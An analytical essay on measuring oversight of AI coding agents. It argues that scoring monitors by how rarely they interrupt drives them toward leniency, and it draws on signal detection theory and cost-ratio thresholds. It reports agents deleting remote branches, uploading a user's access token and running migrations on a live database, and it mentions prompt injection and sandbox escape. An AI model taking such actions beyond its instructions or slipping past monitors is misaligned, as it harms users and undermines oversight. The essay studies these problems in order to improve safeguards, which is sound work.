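# Scoring the oversight of AI agents by how little it interrupts them

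## How agents are checked and which numbers describe the checking

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and send messages, whereas a chatbot only writes text. OpenAI describes an agent as working in a loop. The model reads the user's request and either answers it or issues a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. Other software carries out the call and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user. A long task can take hundreds of steps.

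Nearly all of those steps are harmless. Anthropic keeps an internal log of the ones that were not, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a database in live use. In each case the model took more initiative than the user intended. Other harmful actions happen because the agent misjudges what a command will affect, or because an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). Anthropic's defence is to block the action, whatever the cause.

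### Ways of checking an agent

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits which folders an agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Within those limits, the agent works without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both limits because a hijacked agent with open network access could send private keys to an attacker, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and regain the network. A sandbox only limits how far damage can spread, without checking whether the agent's actions are wise. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with write access to a project can still wreck that project.

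A permission prompt halts the agent until a person approves or refuses an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show a prompt for every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Prompts and sandboxes are often used together. In the setup that OpenAI (2026) describes for its own staff, the sandbox sets where the agent may write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to ask, for instance before it acts outside the sandbox. The drawbacks of prompts are that someone has to be at the keyboard and that people who click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve.

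An automated approver is a model that takes that person's place, reading a proposed action before it runs and either allowing or blocking it. The best-known examples are Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, the equivalent in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode unless the user chooses otherwise. Such approvers do not review every action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the model reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so the agent can do anything the sandbox permits without review.

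The remaining option is to review the agent's work afterwards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported for the trade site IT Brief that OpenAI has a model read its internal coding agents' sessions once they end. The model examines the agents' tool use and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Programmers do something similar on a small scale when they let an agent edit files freely and read through the changes later. This kind of review never delays the agent. It comes too late to prevent the actions it examines, but it can prompt a repair or a new rule.

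### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Here, "monitor" means a person, a fixed rule or another model that checks an agent's actions and can stop them. Each decision a monitor makes has four possible outcomes. It can block a harmful action, which is its purpose, or allow one, which is a missed intervention, or false negative. It can also block a harmless action, which is a false positive, or allow one, which is what happens most of the time.

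Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.1%. A strict monitor blocks 95 of the harmful actions and 8,000 harmless ones. A lenient monitor blocks 80 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones. These could be the same model with two different thresholds, where the threshold is the level of suspicion at which it intervenes. The lenient monitor would have the higher threshold. The last column of the table describes a monitor that never intervenes.

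| | Strict | Lenient | Never intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 91,900 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| False-positive rate | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | 1.2% | 16.7% | undefined |
| Approval rate, all actions | 91.9% | 99.5% | 100% |

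The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks or flags. It is 8.0% for the strict monitor (8,000 out of 99,900) and 0.4% for the lenient one (400 out of 99,900). The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor allows. It is 5% for the strict monitor (5 out of 100) and 20% for the lenient one (20 out of 100). Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, so these monitors have a recall of 95% and 80%.

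Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful. The strict monitor blocks 8,095 actions, of which 95 are harmful, so its precision is 1.2%. A person who checked every block would find a real problem about once in 85 blocks. The lenient monitor blocks 480 actions, of which 80 are harmful, so its precision is 16.7%, or one in six.

It is easy to confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The lenient monitor wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, which sounds close to flawless, and yet five out of six of its blocks are needless. The reason is the base rate. There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless side produces more blocks than all the real catches. Written as a formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

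precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The precision of the same two monitors rises to 92% and 99.5% on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, although neither monitor has changed. Test sets tend to be closer to that mix than to real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the designer of a benchmark chooses how common misuse is, and sets it far above any rate found in deployment. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts will be false in practice.

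The false-positive rate and the miss rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, so they are the better pair for comparing monitors, provided that both are reported. Either one alone can make a useless monitor look good. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of an agent's decisions deserved to be brought to the user's attention. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from raw inputs, flagged 90% of the 50 samples that warranted disclosure, but it also flagged 88% of the 50 that did not. The first figure alone would suggest strong detection. A monitor can also keep false alarms low by flagging almost nothing, but its miss rate will then be high.

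### Counting interruptions

Developers and their customers often care more immediately about whether an agent finished the job without anyone having to step in than about either error rate. The uninterrupted completion rate is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without halting for a person. No standard measure has this descriptive name, but several similar measures are in use.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact measure. In the paper, a fixed security policy determines whether each of an agent's tool calls is provably safe or needs a person's approval. The task completion rate, TCR@*k*, is the proportion of tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task. TCR@0 is therefore the share completed with no interventions, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on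 interventions. The paper also reports the "HITL load" (for human in the loop), which is the total number of interventions across all successful tasks. Because this total excludes failed tasks, an agent can lower its load by failing more often, so the load is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues count interventions on benign tasks and assume that the person would approve each request. This is reasonable for their purpose because they compare agent designs under the same policy, so a better score has to come from better planning. But the comparison works only if the policy stays fixed. If a policy permitted everything, no call would need approval, and TCR@0 would rise to equal TCR@∞.

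Looser versions are common. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, promotes the share of tasks done without human intervention as a management target. Its *Agent Autonomy Score* suggests that teams aim for 70% or more overall, and counts even a reply to an agent's question as an intervention. The guide also warns against penalising people for stepping in where their judgement is useful. OpenAI reports an approval rate, the share of actions that its automated approver lets through. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists that rate under "usability" and recall under "safety". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Another variant is the time between interruptions.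 Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Some of these stops come from the agent or the user rather than a monitor. In Anthropic's data, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and users sometimes interrupt just to supply a missing technical detail. Fewer stops per session might mean that the agent understands its instructions better, that users write clearer instructions, or that the monitor lets more through.

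A monitor that never intervenes gets the best possible score on all these measures, as the last column of the table shows, even though it allows all 100 harmful actions. Its approval rate is 100%, it causes no stops in any session, and the time between its interruptions has no upper limit. The agent finishes every task it is capable of finishing, with no interruptions. Overall accuracy, the share of actions on which the monitor ruled correctly, is also highest for this monitor, at 99.9%, compared with 99.6% for the lenient monitor and 92.0% for the strict one.

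Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring both how well oversight works and how much it burdens people in the same study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this in an experiment on permission rules that users write for themselves. It reports the share of overreaching actions blocked and the share of required actions carried out. It reports the burden separately, as the number of prompts and the total time people spent on prompts and on setting up the rules.

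### Blocks and halts

Whether a block interrupts anyone depends on what happens next. A permission prompt makes the agent wait, whereas an automated approver usually returns the refusal with a reason, and the agent looks for another route. Anthropic describes the effect of a false positive in the automated case as "a single retry". OpenAI tells a refused agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Both companies also limit repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

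The same monitor can earn very different interruption scores depending on how the agent responds to blocks. Suppose that the 100,000 actions in the example make up 5,000 tasks of 20 actions each, that blocks fall on them at random, and that the agent finishes every task in which nothing halts it. If the agent must wait for a person after every block, the uninterrupted completion rate is about 18% under the strict monitor and 91% under the lenient one. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show seven denials, after which the agent found a safer path four times and stopped to ask the user three times. At that ratio, the strict monitor's score rises to about 49% and the lenient monitor's to 96%, though each monitor allows the same number of harmful actions as before. Seven denials are far too few to establish the ratio, but both scores rise whenever the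 agent can work around some of the blocks.

Halts also differ in how much of a person's time they take. VirtusLab contrasts a 30-second answer to a simple question with half an hour spent debugging an agent's failure, yet each adds one to the count. The count also depends on how a system bundles its requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. A person can approve ten separate actions, or vouch for the email once and let the agent carry out all ten.

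A company that replaces the strict monitor with the lenient one avoids 7,600 needless blocks but lets 15 more harmful actions through. An interruption score reflects only the blocks. What happens to a monitor when people select, train or adjust it to improve such a score? And how many needless interruptions are worth accepting to stop one more harmful action?

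## Why a score on interruptions makes a monitor more lenient

A team can improve its interruption score in two ways. It can build a monitor that separates harmful actions from harmless ones more reliably, which may take months, or it can make the existing monitor object less often, which may take a one-line change. Signal detection theory describes the difference exactly. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and David Green and John Swets set out its use in psychology in a 1966 textbook.

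### Thresholds and the ROC curve

In this theory, a monitor gives each action a suspicion score and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. Errors happen because the scores of harmful and harmless actions overlap. The same command to delete a folder may do the clean-up the user asked for or destroy a week's work. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this kind of overlap with a simplified example in which normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, so any cut-off will misclassify some patients.

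Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In a second example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who follows up every woman with at least a 5% estimated chance of breast cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, the radiologist finds 95 of the cancers and alarms 50 of the healthy women. (Swets and colleagues call the lower cut-off "lenient" because it takes less evidence to raise an alarm. Here a lenient monitor is one that lets more through.)

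A monitor that answers only yes or no still has a threshold, and the wording of its instructions can change that threshold. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that comments on proposed code changes. Asking the model for as many findings as possible, instead of only the most certain and critical ones, made it report more real bugs but also more false ones.

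The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so it shows which pairs of rates the monitor can reach. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that every detector's curve has the same two end points. At one end the detector flags everything, and at the other it flags nothing, so it has no false alarms and no detections. Between those ends, a better monitor has a higher curve because it detects more at the same false-positive rate.

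*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how easily a single score can make a move along the curve look like a higher curve. Two people take a memory test with 25 faces they have seen before and 25 new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second person's rates are 98% and 50%. If memory signals follow bell curves of equal width, the two people remember equally well, because the signals for old and new faces are two standard deviations apart in both. But the second person says "old" more readily, which lowers their overall accuracy to 74%, compared with 84% for the first, and makes their memory look worse.

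Wixted also describes a cruder mistake, testing people only on faces they have seen. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces gets a perfect score, even if they remember none of them. Measuring a monitor by its interruptions on harmless tasks has the same flaw, because a monitor that never interrupts gets a perfect score even if it can't recognize a harmful action.

Suppose a second monitor has the same 0.4% false-positive rate as the lenient monitor in the earlier example, but misses 5% of harmful actions instead of 20%. The second monitor is plainly better. But if each task has 20 actions and any block halts the task, its uninterrupted completion rate is 90.6%, compared with 90.8% for the lenient monitor. It scores slightly lower because it makes 15 more halts, all of them justified.

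### Longer tasks need lower false-positive rates

Suppose that a monitor wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability *f* (its false-positive rate), that these errors are independent, and that each one halts the task. The probability that a task of *n* harmless actions is never halted is then (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a share *q* of such tasks to run without a halt, *f* must be at most 1 − *q*^(1/*n*). If tasks are ten times as long, keeping the same *q* requires a false-positive rate about a tenth as high.

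| Harmless actions in the task | Tasks unhalted at a 0.4% false-positive rate | Highest rate that leaves 90% unhalted | Miss rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 0.525% | 18% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.105% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.0105% | 44% |

The miss rates in the last column assume that the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless actions each follow a bell curve. They come from the only ROC curve of that kind that passes through both the strict and the lenient monitor of the earlier example. The exact figures depend on this assumption, but the miss rate rises either way, because a team that keeps the same monitor and the same 90% target has to keep raising the threshold as its agents take on longer tasks.

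The formula assumes that false positives are independent, which is a strong assumption. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score an agent's progress after every action, and warns that these scores generally depend on one another from step to step. A monitor's false positives may well cluster too, for instance because one project's deployment scripts always look suspicious. More tasks would then finish without being halted than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a monitor wrongly blocks either every action in a task or none, 99.6% of tasks would finish at a 0.4% false-positive rate, whatever their length. A team should therefore measure false alarms over whole tasks as well as single actions. *E-valuator* measures them over whole tasks, defining the false-alarm rate as the chance that a successful run sets off the alarm at any point.

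The demand also loosens if some blocks do not halt the task. If *h* is the share of blocks that do, the formula becomes (1 − *hf*)^*n*. In OpenAI's small snapshot, three blocks in seven halted the agent. With that share and a 0.4% false-positive rate, 84% of 100-action tasks and 18% of 1,000-action tasks would finish unhalted. Claude Code loosens the demand far more, because it halts only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the same false-positive rate, independent false positives would halt a 1,000-action task less than once in 10,000 runs. The real figure must be higher, because an agent often proposes a similar action after a block.

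Anthropic says auto mode can tolerate its measured false-positive rate of 0.4% because refusals go back to the agent, which can then try another approach. If each false positive ended the session, that rate would be a serious problem in long tasks. Claude Code does end the run if it reaches the limit on refusals and no user is present to ask. Even so, where the agent can find another route, returning refusals seems much better than raising the threshold for blocking.

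### Rare harm makes most alerts false

Axelsson considers software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He imagines a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records show signs of an intrusion. Even if the software detects every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are real when it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, and about 2% are real when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concludes that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions. He expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, but he inferred this from studies of industrial plants because nobody had yet tested it in computer security.

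His figures also show why a team that watches precision will care more about false positives than about misses. At the lowest false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real falls only from 66% to 58% if the software catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them. The same holds for the lenient monitor for agents, whose precision is 16.7%. Catching every harmful action would raise that only to 20%, whereas halving its false positives would raise it to 28.6%.

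This does not justify leniency, because Axelsson requires both a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70%. In the published results he reviewed, several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and some of those still fell short of 70% detection.

### Users notice one error and not the other

A person who has to approve a harmless command knows at once that the monitor was wrong, and can complain. A missed intervention looks like any other allowed action until someone finds the damage, which may happen much later or never. In the earlier example, users of the strict monitor could complain about 8,000 needless blocks, while they could discover at most 5 misses. A team that adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore raise it, even if all its members care more about misses.

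Looking for misses directly is slow. The lenient monitor allows 99,520 actions, of which 20 are harmful, so a reviewer who sampled allowed actions at random would find about one miss for every 5,000 actions read.

Developers' own tests have the same imbalance. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Collecting such a case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The reported miss rate was 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same calculation puts the false-positive rate between 0.3% and 0.5%.

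Trębacz and colleagues measure Auto-review's usability on real traffic and its safety on sets that include synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Once the system is in use, they measure friction by tracking how often it rejects requests, how much delay it adds and how often users overrule it. They rely on people and models that deliberately attack the system to find what it misses. They tested the code reviewer's recall on bugs people had already found, and they acknowledge that this test cannot be used to judge any new bugs the model reports.

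### Rewarding the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It uses the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers paid this way will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Their formal result concerns a building contractor who divides attention between punctuality, which the client can measure, and qualities such as care over detail, which the client cannot. Three assumptions matter:

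- An hour costs the contractor the same effort whichever way it goes.
- The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the client asks.
- Without any attention to the unmeasured qualities, the job is worth nothing to the client.

If the client adds a bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns extra for time spent on being punctual but not for time spent on care, so he stops taking care and the job becomes worthless. The client should therefore pay a fixed price with no bonus.

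A team that builds and tunes a monitor is in a similar position if its employer rewards it for few interruptions. The first assumption holds even more strictly, because at a given level of monitor quality, moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses. The third holds too, since a monitor that catches nothing is useless however rarely it interrupts. Engineers who care about their work will also look for misses without a bonus. But the result assumes that nobody can measure the neglected part at all, and test sets give some estimate of the miss rate. The case against rewarding few interruptions weakens as that estimate improves, provided the employer also rewards detection.

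The second assumption fails when the "worker" is an automated training process. Training changes a model only in ways the reward favours, so it has no equivalent of the care a contractor takes on a fixed wage. If the reward depends on interruptions alone, training will push the model toward never intervening. Removing the reward would stop the training, so the reward has to include detection.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and those that are hard to measure in another. A company could have one group reduce needless blocks and another search for misses, although whoever sets the threshold would still affect the number of both.

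### When a limit improves the monitor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can also support scoring a monitor on interruptions, because rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier. For example, an engineer who investigates false positives may find that the monitor lacks some information, and supplying it may reduce misses too.

OpenAI's code reviewer shows both kinds of change. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy check, so they moved along the curve, knowingly accepting somewhat lower recall for fewer false alarms. They also let the model read the whole code repository and run code, whereas earlier reviewers typically saw little more than the changed lines. It then caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, so the curve itself had risen. The demand for fewer false alarms may have encouraged this improvement,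 but OpenAI had good reason to want a better reviewer anyway.

A fixed limit is also safer than an open-ended score. Once a monitor meets the limit, its developers gain nothing by making it raise fewer alarms, and can compete only on how much it detects. In E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues first set the false-alarm rate they will accept, then look for the way of combining scores that exposes failing runs soonest. They say the limit is not enough by itself, because a rule that never raises an alarm always satisfies it. Their own procedure needs data from at least 299 successful runs to hold false alarms to 1% with 95% confidence. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and so never raises an alarm.

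A limit on false alarms therefore means little without the detection rate achieved under it. *CURA* (2026) reports both for a monitor that watches agents operating a computer through its graphical interface. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor raised them in 6.6% of successful runs. It missed more than half of the failures, catching 42.3%, typically 31 steps before the run ended. A failure here means a failed task rather than a harmful action.

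Completion rates also need to be reported alongside a measure of safety. In *AgentGuard* (2026), adding a guard to Claude Code raised the share of planted adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly from 25.0% to 62.7%. It also reduced the completion of benign tasks from 49.0% to 42.0% and raised needless refusals from zero to 19.3% of runs. A team that looked only at completion and needless refusals would remove the guard.

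To find out whether a quieter monitor is also better, a team has to run the old and new versions on the same labelled harmful and harmless actions and compare their miss rates at the same false-positive rate. This means raising the old monitor's threshold until its false-positive rate matches the new one's. Suppose a company replaces the strict monitor, which missed 5% of harmful actions, with one that misses 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If the old monitor would miss 20% at that rate, the new one is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. But it still lets through twice as many harmful actions as the old one did at its original threshold.

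## How to weigh a missed intervention against an interruption

In the running example, replacing the strict monitor with the lenient one avoids about 507 needless blocks for each extra miss. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block. Swets and colleagues trace a standard rule for such choices to work on signal detection published in 1954.

### From costs to a threshold

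Let C_F be the cost of a false positive and C_M the cost of a missed intervention, and suppose that an action has probability *p* of being harmful. If the monitor blocks the action, the block is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If the monitor allows it, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when *p* × C_M ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to:

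*p* ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold for blocking an action depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If one miss is as bad as *R* false positives, a monitor should block any action whose probability of being harmful is at least 1/(1 + *R*). This threshold is 50% when *R* is 1, 1/11 (9.1%) when *R* is 10, and just under 0.1% when *R* is 1,000.

The monitor should block an action right at this threshold, even though such actions are harmless 1,000 times out of 1,001. Users who saw only these blocks would think the monitor was broken, even if they agreed that a missed intervention is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption.

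A score that counts only interruptions in effect sets C_M to zero. This raises the threshold to 100%, so the monitor should intervene only when it is certain. Overall accuracy, on which the monitor that never intervenes scored best, gives missed interventions and unnecessary interruptions equal weight.

C_M has to be the harm that a block would avert, which may be less than the whole harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper estimates that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or suffer severe complications, but so do 15% of those whose cancer is caught, so catching it averts a harm of 80, not 95. A needless operation counts as a harm of 5 on the same scale. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The same correction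 applies when a blocked agent finds another route to the same damage.

In Wynants and colleagues' data, a threshold of 31% gives the fewest errors, but the model then misses 12% of cancers. Lowering the threshold to 6% reduces missed cancers to 2% but raises the share of benign tumours wrongly flagged from 15% to 39%. A team that minimises its total number of errors is treating a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, whether or not anyone on the team would defend that choice.

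### From a setting back to its costs

The rule also works in reverse. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

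Many automated approvers give only a yes or a no, so nobody can read off their threshold like this. But two settings of the same monitor are enough to work out a cost ratio. Suppose that the stricter setting has a false-positive rate of *f*₁ and a miss rate of *m*₁, and the quieter one has *f*₂ and *m*₂. For each action, switching to the quieter setting avoids (*f*₁ − *f*₂)(1 − *b*) false positives and adds (*m*₂ − *m*₁)*b* misses, where *b* is the base rate. The quieter setting is better only if the cost ratio is below:

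(*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

Anthropic has published both rates for auto mode with a quick first check alone and with a slower review of whatever that check flags. The first check alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the review, as Anthropic does in practice, changes these to 0.4% and 17%. With these rates, the limit on the cost ratio is 0.779 × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

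| Base rate of harmful actions | The quieter setting is better if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77 false positives |
| 1 in 1,000 | 778 false positives |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,788 false positives |

When harmful actions are rarer, the stricter setting blocks more harmless actions for each extra harmful one it stops, so the quieter setting is easier to justify. Anthropic's results do not include the base rate of harmful actions, so readers cannot tell from them which row applies.

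Anthropic points out that a false positive only makes the agent retry once, so these limits can be converted into time. If a retry takes 20 seconds, 778 of them take a little over four hours of an agent's time. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the quieter setting would be right if the average miss did less damage than a four-hour delay to an agent. Deleting branches that a colleague can restore from a local copy might do less damage than that, but botching the migration of a live database would do more. If every false positive instead took up two minutes of a person's time, the limit would be about 26 hours of work, and the quieter setting could be right even for quite serious mistakes.

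The limit of 778 is uncertain. The two kinds of rate come from separate sets of actions, which may not represent the same kind of work. The gap between 6.6% and 17% amounts to only about five of the 52 harmful cases. Allowing for chance alone, the limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 2,500. The formula also treats all misses as equally bad, and all false positives as equally bad.

Because the limit depends on the base rate, the same setting can imply very different values in different places. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that people in many practical fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation, citing HIV tests and aircraft inspection as examples. Swets and colleagues later gave figures for two blood tests of similar accuracy. One caught 95% of infections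 and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Among low-risk blood donors (about 30 infected per 100,000), choosing the more sensitive test means accepting some 13,000 extra false positives for each extra infection caught. Among visitors to methadone clinics (45,000 infected per 100,000), it means accepting about five.

The manufacturers nevertheless kept the same thresholds for both groups. They had also chosen those thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. An approver with one default threshold has the same problem if some customers run it in disposable test environments and others run it on live systems.

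In the aircraft example, nobody had set a common threshold. The US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases in the 1970s and had technicians look for cracks. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every sound specimen. Missing a crack can kill people, which is a reason to flag many planes, but cracks are so rare that even moderate flagging can ground an unworkable number of sound ones.

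### Net benefit

A company may find it hard to agree on a cost ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, devised a way for medical researchers to compare diagnostic models without settling on one. The method puts catches and false positives on a single scale, called net benefit, and calculates it for a range of cost ratios. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, write it in terms of the threshold probability, which comes to the same thing as:

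net benefit = (true positives − false positives / *R*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cases, which for an agent means the number of actions. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and the cost ratio converts false positives into that unit. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 actions for the monitors in the running example and for a monitor that blocks everything.

| Cost ratio | Strict | Lenient | Never intervenes | Blocks everything |
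|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7,905 | −320 | 0 | −99,800 |
| 10 | −705 | 40 | 0 | −9,890 |
| 100 | 15 | 76 | 0 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 79.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

At a cost ratio of 100, the lenient monitor is as valuable as one that catches 76 of the 100 harmful actions and never blocks anything harmless. It remains the best of the four for any ratio between 5 and 507. Below 5 the company would do better with no monitor, and above 507 it should use the strict one. (Above about 18,000 it should block everything, which is to say it should not use agents for this work.)

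A decision curve plots these values against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold. To find that range, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for upper and lower bounds on how many false positives they would tolerate to find one real case. If a company's managers put the figure between 50 and 300, they can choose the lenient monitor. If their answers run from 200 to 2,000, they will have to narrow the range or find a better monitor.

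Net benefit also reflects whether a model's risk estimates are too high or too low, which the ROC curve does not show. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its curve does not change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer hears that his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy. Similarly, a threshold set by weighing missed interventions against interruptions works only if actions with a stated risk of 10% are harmful about 10% of the time.

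### When a busy person has to answer the alarm

Swets and colleagues cite an explosives detector for luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Because bombs are so rare, it would raise an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. At $10 for each needless search, finding a bomb would cost $50 million, which many governments would pay to save a full airliner. But this calculation holds only if inspectors who have opened millions of harmless bags still search the next one properly.

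Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically analysed this problem for settings such as flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a person, who then looks at the evidence and confirms or overrules the alarm. They modelled the alarm and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly coincide. In the model, the threshold that best balances the alarm's own detections and false alarms, which is the one designers usually choose, does not give the best results for the alarm and the person together. Their combined performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring, and Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account.

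The effect can be large. In a simplified version of the running example, the monitors show a person a permission prompt for each action they flag instead of blocking it. For every 100,000 actions, the person has time to read 1,000 prompts carefully, always judges those correctly, and approves the rest unread. The lenient monitor produces 480 prompts, so the person reads them all and stops 80 harmful actions. The strict monitor produces 8,095, so the person reads about one in eight and stops about 12 of the 95 harmful actions it flagged. The strict monitor is worse here however a missed intervention is weighed against an interruption, because it causes more interruptions and prevents less harm.

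A threshold that produced exactly 1,000 prompts would be slightly better than the lenient monitor's. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would let the person stop about 85 harmful actions. The strict monitor could do as well if it ranked its prompts by suspicion and the person read the most suspicious first.

This is a good argument for leniency in permission prompts and in alerts that people read afterward. It is much weaker for an automated approver that returns its refusals to the agent, because those refusals take nobody's attention until the agent gives up and asks a person. A company that sets the same false-positive target for both kinds of monitor will probably make its approver too lenient.

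Ignoring interruptions is also a mistake. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers accepted this. The US aviation regulator once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Severe, irreversible and very rare losses

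So far C_M has been a single number, but the harm an agent can do ranges from a badly formatted file to the loss of a company's data, and one threshold cannot suit both. A monitor should instead block an action when *p*, the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of that harm is at least (1 − *p*) × C_F. Suppose an edit has a 20% chance of being unwanted, and undoing it would be as bad as two false positives. Measured in false positives, the expected loss is 0.4 from allowing the edit and 0.8 from blocking it, so the monitor should allow it. If a command has only a 0.1% chance of wiping a database, but losing the database would be as bad as 100,000 false positives, the expected loss from allowing it is 100, and the monitor should block it. A 5% threshold would wrongly block the edit and wrongly allow the command.

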